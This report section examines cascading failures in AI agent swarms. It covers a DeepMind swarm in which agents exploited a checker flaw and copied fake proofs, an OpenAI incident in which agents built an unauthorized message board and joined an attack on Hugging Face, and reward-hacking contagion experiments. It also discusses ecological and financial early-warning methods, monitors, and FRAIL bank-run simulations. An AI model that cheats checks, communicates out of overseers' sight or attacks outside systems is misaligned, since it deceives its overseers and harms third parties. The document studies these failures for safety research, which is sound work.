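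The swarm solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw that made the checker accept fake proofs. The fake proofs appeared in the library alongside the real ones, and other agents studied and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the other 34 problems.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains why the pressure to cheat kept rising. Each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so a fake proof left fewer problems for honest agents. It also showed agents that read it how to cheat. This feedback loop led five agents that had first refused to cheat to do so later. One decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff because it saw others cheat without consequence.

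Another nine agents cheated without this hesitation, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) cheated. That percentage is a better measure of how tempting cheating was than the 14% in the headline. More agents might have cheated if the problems had lasted longer.

Agents that objected to the cheating could not remove a proof, reopen a problem or penalize a cheat, and nobody at DeepMind read their complaints until after the run. One agent examined the library, warned three others and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. The DeepMind team compared the library to the commons that Elinor Ostrom studied, and argued that such swarms need graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes. The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in other runs.

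### How the two episodes compare

| | OpenAI agents | DeepMind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A message board the agents built without permission | A library, board and private messages that researchers provided |
| Trigger | News of a working way into Hugging Face | Fake proofs that the checker accepted |
| Speed | From about 20% to over 90% of established board users within hours | 34 problems in 27 minutes |
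| Dissent | Rare, with no reports to humans | 24 of 100 agents objected |
| End | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | The problems ran out |

Incentives probably explain part of the difference in dissent between the two swarms. In DeepMind's swarm, each fake proof took a problem away from honest agents, so the cheating had victims inside the swarm. In OpenAI's swarm, agents had their own tasks, one agent's success did not reduce another's chances, and the victim was an outside company. DeepMind's agents also had an obvious place to complain, though nobody was reading the complaints. But the models also differed, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

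### Contagion or a common cause

Several shared causes could have made the OpenAI agents behave alike without contagion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had solved. Each of those tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the other 700.

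The agents that found the board were therefore unusually likely to be looking for a way to cheat already, so the 90% participation rate is a poor guide to how other agents would have behaved. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, only about 6% of them used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

Training was another shared cause. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while an earlier board existed, and unauthorized communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI erased that board when it rebuilt the package store in early July, without realizing the board's importance. Agents began communicating through the store again within a day of the tests restarting. They set up two boards, and the agent that founded the second, more popular one did not know about the first. The agents cannot have learned to do this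 from old messages in the store, because the rebuild had erased them.

OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran without the system prompts and automated reviews that OpenAI uses in its public products. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. These differences make the incident weak evidence about how often customers' agents would behave this way.

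Common causes explain the attack itself less well, because participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours while the agents' tasks and training stayed the same. The rise followed news of a working method, which suggests that agents influenced one another. But they may have been responding to the news rather than to how many others had joined, since a single announcement that everyone reads can produce the same sudden rise as a chain of recruitment.

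The investigators could tell when agents copied one harmless habit and when they invented it independently. On July 9, an agent created an inbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first. The earliest clear case of copying came the next day, when an agent looked at another's inbox, noted the new convention, and made its own.

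The investigators could trace this because they had the agents' reasoning. They might also be able to tell from the same records which agents drew which others into the attack, but not what similar agents did without the board, because OpenAI had selected most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the agents' use of it.

The evidence for contagion is stronger in DeepMind's swarm, because the method can be traced from one agent through the library to others. The 100 agents took 57 minutes to discover the flaw once. At that rate, the expected number of independent discoveries in the next 27 minutes was about 0.5, but 13 more agents cheated. The comparison is rough because a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain, and the remaining problems were probably harder, which would have made cheating more tempting.

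### What an epidemic model would need to know

Wu and colleagues proposed a model of "collective loss of control" that treats these explanations separately. In accidental mutation, an agent starts to misbehave without an example to follow. In contagion, it adopts another agent's misbehavior. In recovery, it corrects itself or someone contains it.

Suppose agents make M independent decisions, each with probability p of starting misbehavior. The chance of at least one case is

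1 − (1 − p)^M.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and there are 20,000 decisions, the chance is 86%. What happens next depends on the reproduction number,

R = d × q,

where d is the average number of agents that a misbehaving agent passes its work to before it recovers, and q is the chance that each one adopts the misbehavior. Making p ten times smaller reduces the chance of a first case to 18%. But it doesn't change R, so an outbreak that does start can spread just as far.

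A common cause undermines the assumption that decisions are independent. If thousands of agents receive impossible tasks at once, p can rise for all of them, and many first cases can appear together. This could look like an outbreak to an outside observer even if q were zero.

Separating the two would require several kinds of data. To estimate p, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks without contact, many times if misbehavior is rare. If they saw no cases in 20 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 13.9%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs with no cases. To estimate d and q, they would need to record which agent read which message and what it did next, then compare it with similar agents that had not read the message. They would also need to count agents that corrected themselves separately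 from those that someone shut down. The mass exit on July 12 would probably count as a shutdown.

Wu and colleagues point out that agents could gather on one board because of a hidden channel, common inputs or independent discovery. They did not try to reconstruct the OpenAI incident, but examined 14 public setups for testing agents to see whether hidden channels were plausible. In one setup, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange information by default. Another setup blocked a similar attempt. Giving each agent its own environment therefore does not guarantee that it is isolated.

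### Experiments that plant the first cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons. In its 17 experiments, agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told them not to write code just to pass that test and to report any task they could not complete.

In some experiments, Vaid controlled how many cheats an agent saw in a record of its teammates' work. One cheat labeled "accepted" raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Contagion was strong in all three models, but nearly half of the agents running Luna would have cheated without seeing the cheat.

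Much of Luna's tendency to cheat came from one sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in place, and 4 of 68 cheated after Vaid removed it. An ordinary remark about grading can thus be a common cause that affects a whole swarm at once.

Vaid also reports that 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are weaker evidence of contagion because the cheats in these teams arose naturally. A problem that led one agent to cheat may also have led its teammates to cheat.

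The largest experiment placed a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This looks like contagion, but the planted cheater cannot explain why 11% cheated in the first round, because its six neighbors made up only 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted.

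In another experiment, of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with 2 of the 314 that saw an empty record. Seeing honest teammates fail may therefore have caused some of the first cases of cheating. No agent cheated when Vaid repeated the network experiment with a different problem, so the problem also mattered.

The experiments may help explain why DeepMind's objectors achieved so little. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one labeled "accepted". DeepMind's library had accepted the fake proofs before anyone objected. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated.

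Some models resist cheating much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all worked on programming problems, so the exact rates may not apply to other swarms.

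## Whether a collapse can be seen coming

In both swarms, people learned how widespread the agents' cheating was only after most of it had happened. Ecologists have long looked for early warnings of collapse in lakes, fisheries and grasslands. They are especially interested in critical transitions, in which a small change in conditions abruptly shifts a system into a different state. A statistical warning precedes some of these transitions, and a few researchers have started looking for it in groups of AI agents.

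### Adding bass to Peter Lake

A team led by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter tested the idea in Peter Lake, a small lake in Michigan's Upper Peninsula (Carpenter, Cole et al., *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). At first, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. They expected the bass to eat the small fish or scare them into the shallows, which would let larger zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) thrive and graze on the algae. They left a nearby lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged for comparison. If both lakes changed together, the weather would be a likelier cause than the added bass.

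The bass bred, and by late August 2009 Peter Lake had about 1,300 young bass. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

Sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes, and the team calculated the main warning signs from the previous 28 days of daily values. In July 2009, chlorophyll in Peter Lake barely recovered from small disturbances, and each day's value closely resembled the last. It also varied much more than in the other lake for most of that summer, although it had varied slightly less before the experiment. The same signs appeared in 2010 and lasted until late July. The first clear signs came about 13 months before the lakes matched.

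That lead time is measured to the end of the transition. The food web was already changing when the signs appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. Carpenter and colleagues had also created ideal conditions for a warning by changing the lake slowly, taking frequent readings and using a second lake for comparison. Ordinary monitoring rarely has all three conditions, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, in the words of their title, that "early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data".

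### Critical slowing down

The warning signs at Peter Lake come from critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares this to a ball in a well that gradually flattens. The flatter the well, the longer the ball takes to return to the bottom after a nudge.

Let x be the system's distance from its normal level. Between readings, it keeps a fraction a of that distance and receives a new random shock:

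next x = a × x + shock.

If the shocks have variance s², the readings have variance

s² / (1 − a²).

When a is 0.5, the variance is 1.33 times s², and 3% of a shock remains after five readings. When a is 0.9, 59% remains, and the variance is 5.26 times s², about four times as large even though the shocks are no stronger. Successive readings also become more alike, because each carries over more of the one before. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation, and in this model it equals a.

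The carry-over a works like loop gain, and the tipping point comes when it reaches 1.

### When the method fails

A sudden external shock can make a healthy system collapse. The simulated server in the section on runaway loops recovered quickly from a small surge in demand but failed after a larger one. Measuring its recovery from small surges would not have helped predict when the large one would come.

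Some gradual collapses also come without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual warning signs can be missing even in fairly simple ecological models. When a system has several parts, the slowing may barely affect the one that researchers measure. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signs but never have a critical transition.

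Too little data is a more common problem. An estimate of a from n readings is typically off by roughly √((1 − a²)/n). Twenty-eight readings are enough to tell 0.5 from 0.9, but telling 0.85 from 0.9 with reasonable confidence takes about 750 readings at each level.

Honeybee colonies show how hard it can be to predict a collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, simulated a colony approaching collapse. A year of readings gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate, and in a much longer run the signal took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant. They then examined temperatures from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each warning sign by how often it was stronger in a collapsing hive than in a surviving one, so chance would score 0.5. With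 readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests trying simple measurements before sophisticated ones.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by studying only systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations in constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. Some still died out by chance. They selected 266 of these and looked at the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation had risen more often than in a random sample of the simulations.

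This happened because a population that dies out by chance must first move far from its normal level. As it does, successive readings resemble one another and the variance rises. Anyone studying only the 266 collapses would conclude that the signs had predicted them. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted an explicit model of a system nearing a tipping point, it gave no false alarms in the 266 cases. The Peter Lake study does not have this selection problem, because Carpenter's team chose the lake before it changed.

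### Stock markets before a crash

Stock markets have long records that include several crashes, so they are useful for testing whether warning signs appear beforehand. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three American and two European share indexes. For the Dow Jones index, it covered roughly the four years before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, stopping at the market's peak so that the crash would not affect the results. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. The other indexes also showed no slowing down.

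The formula for variance suggests a reason. If random shocks double in size, s² and the variance of the readings both quadruple, but a stays the same. Guttal and colleagues therefore suspect that markets crashed because the shocks grew, not because the market recovered more slowly from each one. They could not tell whether the shocks came from outside the market or from traders reacting to one another, so the feedback loops described earlier may still have been involved.

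Rising variance is an unreliable warning of a crash. A study of 115 years of Dow data found 16 periods in which variance rose very steadily. It matched nine to a later crisis and counted seven as false alarms. One of the nine matches is generous, because the signal ended in May 1927 and the crash came in October 1929. The time from the start of a signal to the crisis ranged from about two months to more than four years. An investor who sold in December 1995, when the signal for the 2000 crash began, would have missed the index more than doubling.

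### The dispute over VPIN

The 2010 flash crash took minutes, so a useful warning would have had to come from much faster data. Three researchers, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, proposed one called VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and measures how lopsided each block is:

|volume started by buyers − volume started by sellers| / total volume.

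If buyers started 700 of the 1,000 contracts in a block and sellers started 300, the result is 0.4. VPIN is the average over recent blocks. A high value suggests that some traders know something others don't, which puts firms that trade with all comers at risk and may cause them to withdraw. According to the magazine strategy+business, the three calculated afterward that VPIN had reached some of its highest levels in recent history an hour before the crash. They filed for a patent and urged regulators to use the measure.

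*VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014) found instead that VPIN peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of how much prices would move in the short run. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a built-in link with trading intensity. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) found that VPIN added nothing to forecasts that already accounted for current volume and price swings.

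Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder to *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that the critics had tested a method they did not advocate. This objection has some force, since Andersen and Bondarenko themselves found that VPIN's behavior depends on exactly how it is calculated. But the critics were right to ask whether VPIN predicts turbulence, because turbulent periods tend to last, and any measure that rises with turbulence will seem to predict more of it. A high reading before one famous crash, calculated afterward, is also the kind of evidence that Boettiger and Hastings warned about. VPIN's supporters would make a stronger case by fixing one version in advance and testing it on future crashes.

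### What to measure in a swarm

Recovery time is the most direct measure of critical slowing down, and operators of AI agents could test it by adding requests and timing how long the system takes to clear them. The simulated server handles 35 requests per step. If it normally receives 30 and a tester adds 20 more, it clears them in four steps. If normal demand has risen to 34, the same test takes 20 steps. The queue is short before both tests, so monitoring only its length would not reveal the loss of spare capacity.

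Retries are easier to count. A growing share of repeated requests means that agents are adding to the congestion that is delaying them, which was how the early internet jammed. Agents that act alike might be herding or sharing an error. Guttal and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that most pairs of Dow stocks moved more closely together before the 2008 crash. With AI agents, an increase in similarity would be more informative than a high level, because copies of one model behave alike even when nothing is wrong. Message rates are also easy to measure, but a sudden jump may mean that a cascade has already begun.

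Variance may be a poor warning sign of collapse in swarms. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured chains of reactions among language-model agents and found that their sizes followed a power law over part of the range, with an exponent between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2.5, chains ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, but each contributes roughly 100 times as much to the variance. A few large chains therefore account for most of the variance, which can jump when one occurs even if the swarm is no closer to collapse.

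In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of critical slowing down among AI agents. They simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in factories, shared what they produced, and could give one another resources or attack. Agents that ran out of resources died. In some communities, each agent had a 50% chance of receiving instructions that suppressed one value, such as benevolence. The researchers estimated the gap between a community's stable population and the level below which it tended to collapse, and compared this safety margin with the carry-over from one day to the next in communities that survived.

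| Value suppressed | Safety margin (agents) | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, although four conditions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The simple formula fits less well. With tradition suppressed, the correlation between a community's present and past turned negative after eight to ten days, whereas a steady carry-over of 0.958 would have left it at about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also compared the communities only after the simulations had finished, and did not use the signal to predict which one would collapse. Attempts to predict collapse from hive temperatures failed.

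Other monitors try to catch a cascade early rather than measure how close one is. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how agents' messages and their network of contacts normally change together, and raises an alarm when the two stray too far from that pattern. The paper reports that changes in the network can trigger the alarm before the messages visibly go wrong. *CASPIAN* (2026) tracks how agents influence one another through messages, memory and tools while they run. It distinguishes cascades that build over several turns from those that happen in a single turn, which leave almost no time for a warning.

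### Whether a warning leaves time to act

A system can weaken over weeks and then collapse in seconds. Spare capacity, the number of agents and the share of them that run on the same model usually change slowly enough for people to measure them and respond. Monitoring these conditions is therefore the most promising way to get a warning, even if the collapse itself would be too fast for anyone to react to.

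The cheating in DeepMind's swarm began when one agent found a flaw, which acted more like a sudden shock than a gradual weakening. The cheating used up the remaining problems in 27 minutes. A monitor that took one reading a minute would have collected 27 readings by then, while Carpenter's team used 28 for a single estimate.

OpenAI's agents kept going for days, which left more time, but staff had already noticed an earlier message board and let the test continue. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) stresses that a warning system needs someone who can act on it, and that what they can do depends on how early and reliable the warning is.

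False alarms make it harder to act on a warning. If a monitor checks a swarm once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000, it will produce about 43 false alarms a month. If a real collapse occurs once a month, someone who investigates every alarm will usually find nothing, and may be slow to respond to the real one. An automatic response would be faster, but it would also act on all 43 false alarms, so it would have to cause little enough disruption to be tolerable more than once a day.

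## Simulating a population of agents before releasing it

A warning may come too late to act on, or not at all, so developers have good reason to simulate many agents together and look for a collapse before release. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, did this with FRAIL, a test bed in which language-model agents with no instructions to cause trouble can still ruin a bank, bankrupt a borrower or leave a project without funding.

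### A bank with fifteen depositors

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. The bank has invested most of that money, so it has to sell investments at a loss to pay them, which can ruin a bank that was sound before the run. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day.

FRAIL's bank has 15 depositors with 15 units of money between them. It holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 at the end of the game but fetches 0.85 if the bank sells it early. Depositors get 1 per unit if they withdraw, and 1.114 if they stay to the end and the bank survives.

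Each round, an agent sees its own balance, the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round, and the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits at the end of that round. It is told the prices and rules, but not that the game lasts 12 rounds. It cannot talk to other depositors or see who withdrew. The agent states a probability of withdrawing its whole deposit, and the software uses that probability to draw the decision at random.

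Each withdrawal weakens the position of everyone who stays. Once the cash is gone, the bank must sell 1/0.85 = 1.18 units of assets to pay out 1. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at the end, while the bank has escaped a debt of only 1.114, so it is about 0.217 worse off. After paying out its cash, the bank has 1.593 more than it needs to pay the remaining depositors. It therefore becomes insolvent once withdrawals reach about

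1.125 + 1.593/0.2166 ≈ 8.48

units, a little over half of all deposits.

A smaller bank shows why withdrawing can be sensible. Suppose two depositors have put in 1 each, and the bank holds 2 units of the same assets and no cash. If one withdraws, the bank can no longer cover what it owes the other, so it fails and the other gets the 0.70 that the remaining assets fetch. If both withdraw, they share 1.70. One depositor's payoffs are:

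| | Other stays | Other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.114 | 0.70 |
| Withdraw | 1.00 | 0.85 |

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither depositor can gain by changing their own choice. Staying is better if the other stays, and withdrawing is better if the other withdraws. Both depositors prefer the outcome in which they stay, but staying is risky. If p is the chance that the other stays, staying pays more on average only when

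1.114p + 0.70(1 − p) > 1.00p + 0.85(1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 0.57. A depositor who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or leave should withdraw.

### How often the agents failed

FRAIL's other two settings pose similar problems. In debt rollover, eight lenders have loans to one borrower that come due in four waves, and each lender can renew its loan or demand repayment. Most of the borrower's assets pay out later, so repaying early forces the borrower to sell them cheaply. In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Pledged money earns no interest while it is held, and backers get it back if the project does not launch.

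Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. They ran each model five times in each setting, with every agent in a run using the same model. The bank failed in 77% of runs. The borrower in the debt rollover setting failed in 83%, and 26 of those 29 failures came before its first assets paid out. In crowdfunding, 23% of projects never launched. Hesitation does less harm there because a backer who holds back does not destroy anything.

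Four of the seven models lost the bank every time. DeepSeek never lost it, but its borrower failed in all five runs, so success in one setting does not reliably predict success in another. DeepSeek ran with less reasoning than its default because its longer reasoning often failed to finish. The reduced reasoning may have affected its results.

Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it could survive if depositors stayed but could easily fail if they left, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for real banks. In another version with better returns and more cash, the bank still survived only 3 of 20 runs.

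Asking for probabilities may also have made failure more likely. An agent that reports a 10% chance of withdrawing probably means it intends to stay. But if all 15 depositors report 10% every round, they will on average have withdrawn 15 × (1 − 0.9⁸) = 8.5 units after eight rounds, enough to make the bank fail. The agents' average reported probability rose toward 53%, so they did more than hedge. Even so, it would be useful to test a version in which agents simply choose, which Fu and colleagues suggest but did not run.

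### How far commitments helped

The researchers then let agents make promises that the software enforced. In one version, the bank offered to pay depositors who promised to stay. In another, it asked them to sign an unpaid agreement, which they could leave with one round's notice. In the last, depositors formed their own coalition, whose members could see how much the group had committed and vote to announce the total to outsiders. The borrower and the crowdfunding project had equivalent arrangements. The share of runs that failed was:

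| | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payment did least for banks and borrowers, probably because the promised money counted as a debt, which led them to offer it sparingly.

Early commitments mattered most, partly because of simple arithmetic. The bank fails after withdrawals of 8.48 units, so once depositors have locked in the other 6.52, or 43% of the total, the rest cannot make it insolvent. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round. Commitments also seem to have reassured the depositors who had not made one, since their reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%. But agents with access to commitments also received fresher information, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information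 from the effect of the commitments.

The results differ greatly between models, which the averages do not show. Coalitions saved the bank in every run with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none with GPT-5.6 Terra. In crowdfunding, every failure under the unpaid agreement and the coalition came from runs with Claude Sonnet 5, which launched the project only when the founder offered payment. A developer who chose a safeguard based on the averages could easily pick one that does not work for its own agents.

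### Other kinds of test bed

Economists have long simulated populations of agents that follow fixed rules. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes software that simulates an economy with millions of agents and is calibrated to national accounts. Its households and firms forecast by extrapolating from the past. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports that such models can match the forecasts of standard economic models. However, a programmer has to write each reaction in advance, so these simulations cannot show how a language model would respond to a rumor.

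Simulations with language models avoid that problem but need much more computing power. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 residents who worked, shopped, traveled and exchanged messages. In one experiment with hundreds of agents, suspending accounts that repeatedly spread inflammatory messages contained the messages better than cutting the links they traveled along. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran 30,000 agents in the same system on 24 A800 chips, taking a little over four minutes to simulate five minutes.

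Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, simulated a social network with a million agents, using 24 A100 chips for up to a week. False news stories prompted more posts than true ones on the same topics. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that not all the agents are active at once, so the simulation was less busy than its size implies. The run had 60 steps, and an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting in each, so about 55% of ordinary agents never acted.

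Concordia simulates social situations in which a program called the game master determines what happens when agents act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with five such situations, including haggling and collective action by workers. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

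Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents that sold restaurant meals or building work. The customer agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, which gave the fastest sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Sellers in such a market would have a strong reason to compete on speed instead of price or quality, much as trading firms do.

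### Designing a stress test

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that moves customers' savings between banks. Its testers should first decide what counts as a failure, such as a bank becoming insolvent, and have ordinary software detect it. FRAIL does this with accounting rules, so the agents' descriptions of events cannot affect the result.

Next, they choose who else is in the population. Other customers might use the same agent, a competitor's agent or no agent at all. The Concordia contest tested each agent both as the majority of a group and as a lone newcomer, which is a good minimum set of tests.

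The testers then introduce a shock, such as a false report about a bank or the sudden withdrawal of a fifth of its deposits. They should try shocks of several sizes, since the simulated server kept running through a small surge but failed under a larger one.

Testers also need to vary how many customers use the agent, as Ross and colleagues did with their language-model traders, and include full adoption. Suppose the loop gain rises in proportion to adoption and reaches 0.95 when everyone uses the agent. At half adoption, the gain is 0.475 and a disturbance grows to 1/(1 − 0.475) = 1.9 times its original size. A tester who extrapolated in a straight line from zero and half adoption would expect it to grow to 2.8 times its original size at full adoption, but it would actually grow to 20 times.

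Network structure needs a separate test. Huang and colleagues, who studied the queue for computing time, kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and changed only how they interacted, so any difference in the results comes from the interaction. For the savings agent, testers could compare customers who see only their own bank's figures with customers who also read one another's messages.

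Each combination needs many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a simulation. Five runs are too few, because even when all five of FRAIL's runs with a given model succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 43%.

Finally, the testers should report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs lose $1 million each and the other ten lose $500 million each. The average loss is about $6 million, the same as for a system that loses $6 million in every run, but the worst 1% of runs lose an average of $500 million instead of $6 million.

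Such a test is large but affordable. Five populations, four shocks, six levels of adoption and three networks make 360 combinations, or 36,000 runs if each combination is run with 100 seeds. A run of FRAIL's bank without commitments needs at most 180 answers from the model, so the whole test needs at most about 6.5 million. At the speed of the 30,000-agent AgentSociety test, that would take about 15 hours. But that test used a small model that gave short answers, and a leading model that reasons at length would cost far more.

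Many small runs reveal more about rare failures than one huge run, but some effects appear only in large groups. When Yang and colleagues gave agents false posts that had already received a dislike, they saw no herding among 100 agents but clear herding among 10,000. Testers should therefore repeat a few of the most worrying combinations at full size.

### Why a simulation can mislead

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. FRAIL tells the agent that it is "simulating the behavior of a single depositor" and reminds it that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of danger, so the agent could be acting out a bank run as described in economics textbooks. The PIMMUR audit found that models often guess the purpose of simulations like this. Giving agents the same instructions and tools they will have after release would make the test less obvious, though a capable model might still notice.

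Another weakness is simulating populations made up of only one model. FRAIL's bank fails after about nine withdrawals, so a bank with ten GPT-5.6 Terra depositors and five DeepSeek depositors might fail even if the DeepSeek agents never withdrew. With eight GPT-5.6 Terra depositors and seven DeepSeek depositors, the result would depend on how the DeepSeek agents reacted to seeing half of the deposits withdrawn. The DeepSeek-only runs don't show how they would react, because the bank never came close to failing in those runs.

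Most of these simulations also leave out people. FRAIL has no deposit insurance and no regulator to step in, and Magentic Marketplace has no human customers. This can make cascades look more likely than they are. When a comment received an initial dislike, agents in OASIS tended to dislike it too, while people in an earlier experiment tended to counteract the dislike. But people can also start a cascade, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did.

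Rare failures are hard to find by running the same simulation over and over. If a collapse happens once in 10,000 runs, it takes about 100,000 runs to see ten of them. A method that needs fewer runs is to save the simulation whenever it reaches a dangerous halfway point and restart it from there many times. If one run in 100 reaches that point and one in 100 of those goes on to collapse, 1,000 runs from the beginning would reach the halfway point about ten times, and 1,000 restarts from there would produce about ten collapses. FRAIL already saves its complete state after every round, so it could support this.

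A test can also go out of date when a company replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B often failed to complete a purchase, while the smaller but more recent Qwen3-4B made purchases and was easy to manipulate. A market of Qwen3-14B agents might have seemed safe only because they often failed to complete purchases. Testers need to repeat at least the most dangerous combinations after every change of model.

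### Comparisons with real data

OASIS has had the most direct check against real data. Yang and colleagues used it to simulate 198 real cases of messages spreading on Twitter, then compared how many users the real and simulated messages reached and how they spread. The typical error was about 30%. The simulated messages reached about the right number of people, but through chains of sharing that were too short. A model that underestimates the length of these chains may also underestimate how far a fault can travel from its source.

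Piao and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated residents of Columbia, South Carolina, with records of real movements during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Both groups traveled less as the storm arrived and recovered afterward. But the agents received weather updates, so it is unsurprising that they stayed at home, and the match was worse at the height of the storm, when accuracy matters most for a stress test. In another experiment, agents who received $1,000 a month spent more and were less depressed. A trial in Texas found the same, which confirms the direction of the effects but not their size.

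FRAIL and Magentic Marketplace have not been checked in a comparable way. Fu and colleagues state that their results are not forecasts of real crises, and Bansal and colleagues used invented customers and businesses. These simulations can show that a failure is possible and help compare safeguards, but they cannot yet reliably estimate how likely it is.

### What funders think is missing

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that most safety tests still examine models in isolation, and that researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how groups behave.

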